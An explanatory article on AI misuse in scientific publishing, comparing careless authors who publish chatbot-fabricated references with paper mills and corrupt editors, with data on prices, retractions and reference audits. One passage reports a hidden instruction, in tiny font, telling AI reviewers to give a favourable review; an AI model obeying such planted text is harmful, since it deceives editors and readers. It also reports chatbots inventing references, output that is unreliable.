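# Careless and capable offenders in AI misuse: where the harm concentrates

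## Who counts as a careless offender, and who as a capable one?

AI misuse is any use of an AI system that breaks a law or a professional rule, or that injures other people. Some of the people who misuse AI are careless, or want to do harm but have little idea how. Others are skilled, organised and hard to catch. AI developers, publishers and public bodies design safeguards, meaning measures that prevent, detect or punish misuse, and they have to decide which of these people to design for. The choice depends largely on who causes most of the harm. Scientific publishing has an unusually detailed record on this question because the evidence stays in print, where anyone can inspect it.

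Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, was using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that language models make things up, so he checked the references. An editor still queried one, and it turned out that the chatbot had inserted an article that did not exist, Topaz recalls in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*. By then the reference had passed several layers of peer review, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Topaz later led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers for such fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist and are often produced by a language model.

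A company registered in Russia is a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated or low-quality research papers, or places on their author lists. Its website offered authorship positions individually, each with a button leading to a payment page. When the company noticed that researchers were watching, it added 17,763 fake contracts to the site, with titles adapted from published articles. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected the advertisements of this firm and six others, across seven countries, and found a median price of 788 US dollars for first place on an author list.

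### Intent, skill and organisation

"Unsophisticated", the usual word for people at the lower end of misuse, conflates three things: whether they meant to deceive, whether they could do it well, and whether they had an organisation behind them. Topaz, for example, is an expert who didn't mean to deceive, while someone who buys an authorship slot from a paper mill does mean to deceive and may have no relevant expertise.

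*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends sorting cyberattackers by skill and organisation, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyist hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Everyone on it intends to attack something. In publishing, much of the trouble comes from people who meant no harm, so intent has to be classified separately.

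The US Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service. Under its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), people act intentionally when they aim to carry out the act, knowingly when they are aware of it, and recklessly when they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An institution that finds recklessness cannot also find that the person acted knowingly or intentionally. Honest error is not misconduct. Showing that a researcher should have taken more care is not enough for a misconduct finding unless the researcher knew of the risk in the particular circumstances.

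That last condition divides the careless group. An author who pastes in twenty chatbot references unchecked is arguably reckless if they have read that chatbots invent references, but merely negligent if they have never heard of the problem. Readers could not tell which from the paper. Topaz checked and missed one, which looks like honest error. Many authors in his audit seem to have been less careful. In 91% of the affected papers he found only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably "honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output", as he put it in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Not verifying the output at all is careless in the ordinary sense, however an institution would classify it.

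A *careless offender* breaks a rule through negligence or indifference, without a worked-out plan to deceive. A *low-skill offender* intends harm or deceit but lacks the expertise to do it well without help. A *capable offender* is a person or group with the expertise, organisation or position to cause harm and avoid detection. The definition includes position because a journal editor who accepts papers for money can cause harm without knowing how to forge data.

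| Case | Intent to deceive | Skill | Organisation | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors whose own editorial cites nonexistent articles | None shown | High in their field | None | Careless |
| Author who hides an instruction to AI reviewers in a manuscript | Yes | Little needed | None | Low-skill |
| Buyer of a place on a mill's paper | Yes | Little needed | Hired from the mill | Low-skill |
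| Scientist who fakes data alone | Yes | High | None | Capable |
| Paper mill | Yes | High at passing checks | A firm with clients and contacts | Capable |

The editors in the first row are real and ran the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. At least nine of the 31 references in their editorial pointed to nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or author names. Retraction Watch reported that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the piece in November after the editors' answers did not resolve the matter. Professional standing evidently does little to prevent carelessness. The hidden instruction is also real. It was addressed to any AI model that read the paper, asked for a favourable review, and was written in a tiny font coloured to match the graph around it.

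A paper can also have just one careless author among several. Retraction Watch's *Journal taking ‘corrective actions’ after learning author used ChatGPT to update references* (2024) describes a paper whose original manuscript had correct references. A co-author introduced errors by using ChatGPT, instead of ordinary referencing software, to insert the references, and the author who submitted the paper did not know.

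Paper-mill buyers are the hardest offenders to place on a single scale from careless to capable. They know they did not do the work, and they often have a career reason to pretend they did. *An Investigation Showing How Fake Academic Papers Contaminate Scientific Literature* (Joelving, Labbé and Cabanac, 2025) explains that candidates for a full professorship in Egypt need at least five publications in two years, and that studies in journals listed by the big citation databases earn extra points and escape further scrutiny. Buyers pay the mill for the skill they lack, and the published paper carries their names but not the mill's. One Russia-based mill claimed on its website to have sold 5,961 co-authorship places by March 2022, according to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021). Counting the names on those papers could give several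 thousand low-skill offenders, although one capable offender produced the papers.

### How a paper gets into print, and what happens if it should not have

A researcher submits a manuscript to a journal, where an editor, usually an academic with another job, either rejects it or sends it out for peer review. The reviewers are other researchers in the field who volunteer their time, typically assume that the research is real, and do not look for fraud. If the editor accepts the paper, the journal publishes it and in many cases charges the author a fee, which it would not collect for a rejected paper. Some paper mills use a broker to get their papers accepted, often through cooperating editors or journals. Databases such as Scopus and Web of Science then index the articles of the journals they cover, and employers treat that listing as a mark of quality. If somebody later finds a fault, the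 journal can publish a correction. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a correction suits a small error that does not change the conclusions or involve misconduct. The journal can also publish an expression of concern while it investigates, or issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Retractions are rare, and Joelving and colleagues cite a rate of about one paper in 5,000 for 2022.

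A retraction is weak evidence of the author's intent. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, now lists both paper-mill fraud and undisclosed use of AI as grounds for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers in a batch, the batch can include papers by authors who had no part in the fraud. Editors also disagree about the careless cases. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, would retract any paper with an invented reference, whereas David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health would first ask how much the study's results depend on it. Identical papers could therefore add to the retraction count at one journal but not at another.

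### Measuring concentration

*Concentration* is the share of cases, or of harm, that comes from a small fraction of the offenders. For the top 1%, it is the number of cases from the most prolific 1% of offenders divided by the total number of cases, or the harm done by the most harmful 1% divided by the total harm.

Suppose there are 1,000 offenders: 990 careless authors who each publish one bad paper a year, and ten capable offenders who each publish ten. The capable offenders, 1% of the total, would produce 100 of the 1,090 bad papers, or about 9%, and careless authors would produce the rest. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found something like this pattern in fabricated references, which were spread thinly across many papers.

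Suppose a careless paper does one unit of harm, because a reader wastes an hour hunting for an article that does not exist, and a capable offender's paper does 100, because a laboratory runs experiments on an invented result. (Two scientists at Wayne State University in Detroit did run such experiments, based on a 2018 cancer paper that the journal later withdrew for falsified material.) Total harm is then 990 + 10,000 = 10,990 units, and the ten capable offenders account for 91% of it, even though the cases are spread across many people.

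The weight of 100 is invented, and the result depends on it. The two groups do equal harm when a capable offender's paper is 9.9 times as damaging as a careless offender's. Below that ratio, the careless majority does more harm, and a mill's paper that nobody reads might well fall below it.

How concentrated real figures look also depends on the denominator. *The 1 % of the population* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) followed 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 and found that 1% of them accounted for 63.2% of all convictions for violent crime. That is 1% of everyone, including the 96% with no such conviction. The same group makes up 26% of the people with at least one, and it is much less startling that about a quarter of offenders had nearly two thirds of the convictions. The most persistent 3% of offenders had 19.8%. Unlike in the invented example, concentration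 did not rise with seriousness. The 1% had 59.5% of convictions for aggravated violence, slightly below its share of all violent crime convictions. Convictions also cover only the people whom the police and courts caught. If some kinds of offender are more likely to be caught and counted, the measured concentration may partly reflect who is easy to catch, which is called *detection bias*.

### The harm identity

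Concentration describes how harm divides up. To see why it divides that way, and what might change it, break the total into four factors:

**total harm = number of offenders × attempts per offender × chance of success × harm per success**

Murray and colleagues build their models of AI-assisted attacks from the same four quantities. When the averages are taken over a whole group, the equation is true by definition, because attempts per offender is total attempts divided by offenders, the chance of success is successes divided by attempts, and so on, so that everything cancels except total harm. For careless people, an "attempt" is an occasion on which they break the rule, such as submitting a manuscript with unchecked references, even though they aren't strictly attempting anything. It succeeds if nobody stops it.

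The equation has to be worked out for each group separately and the results added. In the example, let each careless author submit two bad manuscripts a year and each capable offender 20, with an even chance of acceptance for all:

- careless: 990 × 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 990 units
- capable: 10 × 20 × 0.5 × 100 = 10,000 units

Harm per success may also rise with volume. Steven Zielske, one of the two Detroit scientists, went through about 150 papers on the molecule he was studying and judged that most looked fake. His first grant application on the subject failed, and one reviewer commented that the field was crowded, which no single fake paper could have caused.

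AI could change any of the four factors. It can add offenders, because an author who would never have deliberately invented a reference can now publish one by accident, and people who lacked the skill to deceive may now think it worth trying. It can increase the number of attempts by making each one quicker. It can raise the chance of success, since invented references come correctly formatted and include the names of real researchers. It can also make an old kind of carelessness more harmful. Sloppy citations used to mean a wrong page number or a misreported finding, Topaz told 林, but the article cited did exist. The general term for the increase in what someone can do with an AI model over what they could do without it is *uplift*.

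Which change adds the most harm depends on the starting numbers. In the example, harm would rise by 8,910 units if AI made careless authors ten times as numerous, and by 10,000 if it instead let the ten capable offenders submit twice as often.

For cybercrime, rough estimates can replace the invented numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, using nine human experts for one of them and experts simulated by language models for all nine. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised expected harm. All four factors contributed and none dominated, and neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, and the models available to attackers have improved considerably since. Every attacker in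 the scenarios intends harm, so the estimates cover low-skill and capable offenders but not careless ones.

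## How do paper mills work, and how few people do they depend on?

Paper mills advertise for customers, which makes their business more visible to outsiders than most organised deception. In March 2024 a mill based in Iraq offered authorship places on a study of solar-energy storage for 350 to 600 US dollars each. The mill named the target journal, Springer Nature's *Energy Systems*, and said the paper had already passed the revision stage. In September the journal published a paper with exactly the advertised title, as Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* reports. Springer Nature says it will investigate. If the advertisement was accurate, the mill was still looking for authors when the paper was most of the way through peer review.

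A sale like this involves four roles. The mill produces a manuscript, and a broker finds somewhere to publish it. An editor, or whoever else controls what a journal or conference accepts, approves it. The customer pays to appear as an author. One business can fill several of these roles. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that "brokerage" may be a better name than "paper mill" for some of the organisations it studied.

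### What the mill sells, and who buys it

Richardson and colleagues built the BuyTheBy dataset from the sales material of seven mills. It contains 18,710 advertisements from March 2020 to April 2026, which list 20,598 priced positions on 5,567 products. Nearly nine in ten positions are on academic articles, but an Indian mill also sold textbook authorships, design registrations and patents, which count towards promotion in India.

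| Place in the author list | Positions priced | Median price (US dollars) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | 788 | 57 | 5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | 676 | 54 | 5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | 570 | 48 | 4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | 560 | 42 | 3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | 420 | 36 | 1,800 |

Richardson (2026), in *A scientific paper will cost you around $800*, calculates that buying all five author places at the median price would cost about 3,000 dollars. Prices vary widely between mills, probably because their customers' incomes do. The Indian mill charged no more than 200 dollars for a place on an article.

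Four of the seven mills never name the target journal, but they often give its rank and the database that indexes it, for example "Scopus Q1". Almost two thirds of all the advertisements mention Scopus. Customers are evidently paying for a publication that their employers will count, and many don't mind which journal it appears in.

These are asking prices, and the dataset does not record whether anyone paid them. Richardson and colleagues chose mills whose advertisements were easy to collect, and the dataset includes no mills from China or Iran, where Richardson says the trade is huge. So BuyTheBy is a good guide to what some mills charge, but it can't reliably show how large the market is.

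Many papers advertised for sale on social media were later published. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 offers from over 200 channels and searched for the titles in the conference proceedings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body and one of the main publishers in computing. They found 1,720 of the papers, spread over 286 conferences, with more than 6,500 co-authors in 55 countries. At the worst-affected conference, nearly a quarter of the papers had been for sale. In *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published*, Brainard (2026) reports that by August the count had passed 2,000, nearly half of the 4,407 titles advertised, and IEEE had retracted 66.

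Paper mills' customers include senior academics who could presumably have written a paper themselves. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner traced 1,517 papers in 380 journals to a European mill known as Tanu.pro, mainly through the email addresses it created for submissions. They compared 77 of these papers, all from Springer journals, with 77 similar papers that showed no sign of a mill. Professors, department heads and others in top university posts made up 44% of the authors on the mill's papers and 30% on the others. Buying papers may be close to normal in some places. In a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write one for them, or writing one for someone else.

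### How a paper gets accepted

João de Deus Barreto Segundo manages six journals at a medical school in Brazil. Soon after Scopus began indexing one of them, he received a series of business proposals, according to *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature*, an investigation by Joelving, Labbé and Cabanac republished in Popular Science. A university administrator in Iraq offered 500 dollars for each accepted paper. The administrator denied any improper intent and said the money was for publication charges, but the Brazilian journal doesn't charge authors. The editor of an Egyptian journal wanted 30% of the publication fee on every article he passed along, and said he had made the same proposal to some 280 journals.

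Other intermediaries have offered much more. Nicholas Wise, a fluid dynamics researcher at Cambridge who investigates fraud in his spare time, found Facebook posts in which a Chinese mill, Olive Academic, offered to pay editors for accepting papers. Further investigation turned up payments of up to 20,000 dollars and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed on, according to GWU's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*. The journal *Science* and Retraction Watch then investigated and identified more than 30 editors of reputable journals, though Research Professional News describes the improper conduct as alleged. One mill had offered an editor 3,000 dollars per accepted paper. A five-author paper brings in that much at median prices, so a mill paying it must charge customers well above the median.

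Paper mills favour special issues, which collect papers on one theme, because guest editors often run them separately from the journal's regular board. A single corrupt guest editor can accept a whole batch. Undark's *In a Tipster’s Note, a View of Science Publishing’s Achilles Heel* (2023) describes an alleged network of authors and guest editors whose names Wise connected with at least 60 journal issues. In 2022, a chief editor's concerns about one special issue at Hindawi, then a division of Wiley, led to an investigation of "coordinated peer review rings", the publisher's term for groups of editors and reviewers who pushed one another's manuscripts through. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports the first results. Wiley has since retracted more than 11,300 papers and closed 19 Hindawi journals.

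A mill can also get papers published without a corrupt editor. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, and Abalkina and Kleiner found evidence that some of Tanu.pro's papers were submitted with fake reviewers. The editor may be honest but too busy to check. Jillian Goldfarb, a former editor of the journal *Fuel*, was assessing more than 50 papers a day.

Once a mill finds a weak journal, it sends more manuscripts there. Sabina Alam, who runs the ethics team at Taylor & Francis, says mills look for a way in and then "start kind of slamming in the submissions". Her team found nearly 1,000 manuscripts at a single journal that showed signs of coming from a mill.

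### Forty-five editors

*PLOS ONE*, a large general science journal, publishes the name of the editor who handled each article. Richardson and colleagues used those names to look for editors who had accepted an implausible number of bad papers. Their data covered 18,329 editors and 276,956 articles, 702 of which had been retracted.

The test compares each editor's record with what the journal's retraction rate at the time would predict, because a simple count would be unfair to editors who had handled many papers or served in years with many retractions. If an editor's papers have probabilities of retraction p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the expected number of retractions is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. The Poisson binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads from coins whose biases can differ, gives the chance of reaching any higher number by luck. For an editor with 100 papers, each with a 0.25%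 chance of retraction, the expected number is 0.25, and the chance of five or more is about six in a million.

Testing 18,329 editors at the usual 5% cut-off could flag about 900 of them by chance. Richardson and colleagues limited these false flags with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the editors from the least to the most probable record, finds the last rank k at which the probability is no more than 0.05 × k/18,329, and flags everyone up to that rank. On average, at most about 5% of the flags should be false.

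Twenty-two editors had accepted unusually many papers that the journal later retracted. Thirty-three had accepted unusually many that drew comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly post concerns about published research. A further test flagged editors whose own submissions went unusually often to other flagged editors. Counting each editor once, the three groups included 45 people, or 0.25% of the journal's editors. They had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of the retracted ones. Roughly 212 of their 3,600 papers were retracted, or about 6%, compared with 0.18% for the other editors.

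More than half of the 45 editors had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One tightly connected group, with members in four countries, served between 2020 and 2023 and sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted, with nearly identical notices. Richardson told *Nature*, in remarks that Pesquisa FAPESP reprinted, that there is "no way that it is just a couple of bad authors".

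The result doesn't show that 45 people caused 30% of the fraud. The test picks out editors because they have many retractions, so some concentration is built in. The way journals investigate adds more. According to Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review* (2022), the journal's notices described each paper as part of "a series of submissions" with shared problems. Investigators who find one bad paper look next at the same editor's other papers, while a lone fraud elsewhere gets less scrutiny. Counting all 18,329 editors also exaggerates the concentration, because most of them never accepted a paper that the journal retracted. The 490 or so retractions outside the flagged group can have involved at most about 490 editors.

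The test can also miss corrupt editors. It would not flag an editor who handled three papers, one of them later retracted, because among so many editors that often happens by chance. Journals also miss most mill papers, so some corrupt editors will have clean records. And a flag shows only that an editor's record is very unlikely to be luck. The editor may have taken money, done favours for friends, or been repeatedly fooled by fake reviewers.

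Richardson and colleagues repeated the exercise on the ten Hindawi journals with the most retractions and PubPeer comments. They also tried it on IEEE conferences, treating each conference as one editor because they had no usable data on the organisers. For the conferences, they also checked for tortured phrases, the garbled technical terms left by software that disguises copying.

| Where | Number tested | Flagged for retractions | Flagged for PubPeer comments | Flagged on another test |
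|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* | 18,329 editors | 22 | 33 | 88 for very fast acceptance |
| Ten Hindawi journals | All named editors | 53 | 52 | 96 for very fast acceptance |
| IEEE conferences since 2003 | 19,969 conferences | 84 | 158 | 183 for tortured phrases |

Fast acceptance, within 30 days of submission, is the weakest of these signs, since *PLOS ONE* used to encourage its editors to be quick. The conference results are stronger evidence, because at least seven conference series had an abnormal number of papers with tortured phrases every year they ran, for three years or more, which suggests a problem with the people in charge.

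The publisher Frontiers found a similarly small group in a different way. After a reader noticed a conflict of interest in one article's peer review, its staff followed the connections to about 35 authors, some of whom appeared to be colluding as reviewers and editors. *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025) reports 122 retractions at Frontiers and more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers that deserve scrutiny, though nobody has shown that all 4,000 are bad.

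### Papers made in batches

Richardson and colleagues also looked beyond editors, using duplicated images to find organised production. If two papers report different experiments with the same picture, at least one of them is wrong. The team linked papers that PubPeer users had found sharing images and kept clusters of at least 30, which left 2,213 papers in 20 clusters. The largest contained 622. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers, even though the shared images imply that the studies did not happen as described.

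The team divided the clusters into tighter groups and used Shannon entropy to measure how widely each group was spread over years and publishers. If p is the share of a group's papers from a given year, the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the papers come from one year and highest when they are spread evenly. Nearly every group was far more concentrated on both measures than expected by chance. That pattern fits a mill that makes a batch of papers from one bank of images and places them through a few contacts. It doesn't show what share of image fraud is organised, because the team had left out the small clusters where a lone cheat would appear.

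The mills, or their customers, also seem to prefer some subjects. Across six neighbouring fields of RNA biology, journals corrected a steady 1.5% to 2.5% of papers, so readers were probably checking each field about equally. Retractions varied much more, with a rate of about 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and a peak of around 4% for work on microRNAs in cancer. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

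### Journal hopping

Losing a few editors and journals should hurt a mill that depends on them. The strongest collective penalty for a journal is deindexing, when Scopus or Web of Science stops covering it and many universities stop giving credit for its papers. Richardson and colleagues studied how one business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), responded to deindexing. ARDA offers conferences, thesis writing and publication in a list of journals where it guarantees acceptance. The team traced the list's history through archived copies of ARDA's website.

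ARDA's list had 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. The firm kept changing the list, and offered 188 different journals over that period. Of the 39 Scopus journals on the list in 2020, Scopus later dropped 13, or a third, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. A group that Scopus dropped in 2020 or 2021 disappeared from ARDA's site in May 2021, and new journals replaced them. Richardson and colleagues call this *journal hopping*. Deindexing destroyed the value of particular journals but didn't stop the firm from expanding its list.

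Seventeen of the 188 were suspected hijacked journals, where a mill has taken complete editorial control of a once legitimate title and so has no need to bribe an editor. The team downloaded the archives of five journals on the list, which held more than 20,000 documents in total. Science Chronicle (2025) names the five as *HIV Nursing*, *Russian Law Journal*, *Res Militaris*, *The Journal of Pharmaceutical Negative Results* and an Egyptology journal. The share of articles unrelated to the journal's stated subject ranged from 34% to 98.7%. *HIV Nursing*, for example, had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

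Deindexing is also slow. In 2021, the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a surge in submissions and in requests to change authors. Web of Science did not drop it until May 2025. The publisher has put warning notices on over 1,000 of the journal's articles and retracted 119 in October 2026 alone, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Scopus and Web of Science each drop around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

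### Crude text, skilled placement

Some of the writing that gets through this system is dreadful. Someone who copies a paper can run it through software that swaps words for synonyms, so that a plagiarism checker no longer recognises it. The software replaces technical terms too. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (Besançon, 2025) gives examples such as "herbal language processing" for "natural language processing" and "invulnerable framework" for "immune system". Besançon points out that researchers whose English is weak seldom make this kind of mistake, because they know the standard terms of their own field.

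Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, and his colleagues used the mistake to detect suspect papers. Their Problematic Paper Screener searches about 130 million papers every week for known tortured phrases and eight other kinds of warning sign. A person then checks the suspect papers, because an article about tortured phrases also contains a lot of them.

In October 2026 Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported that IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, had retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained tortured phrases, although the article's figures for the three series involved add up to 80. One paper discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", meaning smart grids and smart homes. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022) reported that IOP had retracted 350 papers from two conference proceedings in 2022 after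 finding "systematic manipulation of the publication process". Those proceedings were also full of tortured phrases.

A tortured phrase in a published paper doesn't prove that a mill wrote it or that somebody arranged its publication. A lone plagiarist can use the same software, and reviewers sometimes don't read what they review, so they could miss even "herbal language processing". But if the cause were carelessness scattered among thousands of reviewers, the bad papers would be scattered too, and many are clustered together. IRIT's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, a running count from Cabanac's laboratory, lists 418 papers with tortured phrases from one IEEE conference in 2024, all since retracted. Either the organisers let them in or nobody was reviewing. According to Retraction Watch's *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired* (2026), Sage retracted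 34 papers from an engineering journal in August 2026, citing tortured phrases, suspected third-party involvement, citation manipulation and problems with peer review.

These papers can be badly written and still get published because the mills are skilled at finding out which guest editor will cooperate or which journal Scopus has just added. Mills also try to conceal their work by changing titles between the advertisement and the published paper, and Tanu.pro used more than 60 suspicious email domains. The customer needs only money and a willingness to lie. Classifying offenders by the quality of their output would therefore put a capable mill in the low-skill group, and a safeguard that catches bad writing would not affect the mill's contacts with editors.

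Retraction rates also vary widely by publisher. By September 2026, IOP had retracted 76% of its known papers with tortured phrases, IEEE 46%, Springer Nature 25% and Taylor & Francis 8%. Some publishers don't update the records IRIT relies on, so the low figures may be underestimates.

### How much of this is new?

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected mill papers has been doubling every 1.5 years. The number of retracted papers has been doubling every 3.3 years, and the number of all scientific papers every 15 years. Over six years, those rates would multiply mill papers by 16, retractions by about 3.5 and all papers by 1.3. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers in the team's collection, and the team expects that only about a quarter of all suspected mill papers will ever be retracted.

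The 1.5-year figure is the least secure of the three. It is based only on papers that somebody has identified, so better detection would look the same as more fraud, and Richardson and colleagues accept that organised fraud may always have been extensive. The figure can't reflect much help from chatbots, because the team fitted its trends to earlier papers and projected them forward from 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

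Paper mills used brokers, special issues and peer-review rings before a language model could write a passable paper. The earliest paper retracted over suspected mill involvement dates from 2004. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers* (2021) reports that Springer Nature and IEEE retracted more than 100 computer-generated papers in 2014. Its *Russian site says it has brokered authorships for more than 10,000 researchers* (2019) describes a Russian website that had 344 articles for sale by July 2019, some of them already accepted by journals.

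Generative AI has probably changed the first step. Brian Perron, who teaches social work at the University of Michigan and has written about paper mills, told Retraction Watch that mills are probably using AI for the writing while still managing the route to publication themselves. That is an informed guess, since nobody has published a mill's accounts. Prices don't settle the question either, because the Indian mill's median price for the first author position on a textbook fell from about 180 dollars to 84 between June and December 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have been the cause.

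If Perron is right, mills can make more attempts for the same money, and their text will be harder to spot. A language model can reword a stolen paper without mangling the technical terms, which would remove the Screener's best-known clue. The chance of success may change less, because a mill with an editor's cooperation never needed good prose.

Richardson sees no sign that AI is putting paper mills out of business, even though a researcher can now generate a paper for almost nothing. He told Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* (2026) that demand has held up because jobs and funding are scarce and the penalties for buying are light and rare. The Russian mill in BuyTheBy had 85 topics on its newer website in April 2024 and 491 two years later. A catalogue can grow because papers aren't selling, but a mill that had lost its customers to chatbots would have little reason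 to keep adding topics.

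## How much careless generated text reaches journals, and who puts it there?

Much of the generated text in journals seems to come from authors who did not read what a chatbot gave them, rather than from paper mills, which deceive on purpose. The introduction of a 2024 paper on lithium batteries in *Surfaces and Interfaces* began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". A paper in *Physica Scripta* contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. The co-authors, reviewers and editors either missed these phrases or let them pass.

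Both papers are in Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*, which relies on Guillaume Cabanac's search strategy. The list has 92 entries, one of them a duplicate, and includes an encyclopedia article on superconductors, a thesis and a journal editorial. Only four entries carry a note of retraction or removal, though the list may be out of date. Alex Glynn analysed a larger collection of 768 examples in *Academ-AI* (2024). They seem to appear in journals with higher citation rates and higher fees, which should be able to afford careful checking, although such journals may also have more readers to notice a stray sentence. Publishers had corrected very few of the examples. According to *Scientific slop*, some publishers have deleted telltale phrases without a proper correction notice.

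These lists can't show how common unread text is, because an author who deletes one telltale sentence never appears on them. Authors' declarations are no better a guide. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University found 76 papers that disclosed the use of AI writing tools among more than 75,000 published since 2023, although 70% of journals had clear rules on the matter.

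### Counting references that do not exist

References give a better measure, because a cited work either exists or does not. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, distinguish fabricated references from two older faults, using examples about the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Citing Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* with the wrong year is a bibliographic error. Citing the book for a claim about research ethics that Kuhn did not make in it misrepresents a real source. A fabricated reference would name a book that Kuhn never wrote.

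A language model produces a reference by predicting likely words, so invented references tend to look right. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented from 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they supplied. Those experiments don't show how many invented references are published, since authors can check them before submitting.

To measure what gets through, Yin and five colleagues, including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers come from four collections. Three consist of preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth is a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

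The team looked up each title in an index built from two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired titles that software had garbled, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real works still had no match, because no database listed them or the title was still garbled. That was already true before chatbots, and the unmatched rate stayed fairly flat from 2020 to late 2022. The team therefore treated the earlier rate as background error and counted only the excess:

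**fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models**

If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% have none now, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.4%. The method doesn't identify which ones they are.

| Collection | References checked (millions) | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
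| bioRxiv | 21.2 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data stop in August, so Yin and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The team must have scaled that figure up, because 0.27% of a month's references in the sample would be only about 800. A modest error in the 0.27% rate would change the total a lot.

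Other changes could also raise the excess, such as authors citing more work too new to be in the databases. But papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use had more unmatched references, and the steepest rise came in mid-2024, which may be when authors started asking chatbots to find sources as well as to write. The method also misses some fabrications because it checks only titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a reference with the title and venue of a real paper but an entirely wrong list of authors.

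Topaz's team looked for individual fabricated references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team's software retrieved the record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference. If they differed, the software searched four databases, and a title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers (Retraction Watch misprints the first figure as 4,406). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for 2026, up to 18 February.

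Affected papers have become about ten times as common, and they contain more fabricated references on average. The team's rates per 10,000 papers imply about 1.1 fabricated references per affected paper in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026.

Yin and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in a single month is twice Topaz's count for three years. Much of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz's team excluded. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit covered only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier and left out the other 23%. A nonexistent article has no identifier of its own, so most fabrications are probably among the excluded references. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers' software had attached the wrong identifiers to the fabrications Topaz caught.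 The same reader claimed to have found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references that listed both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors.

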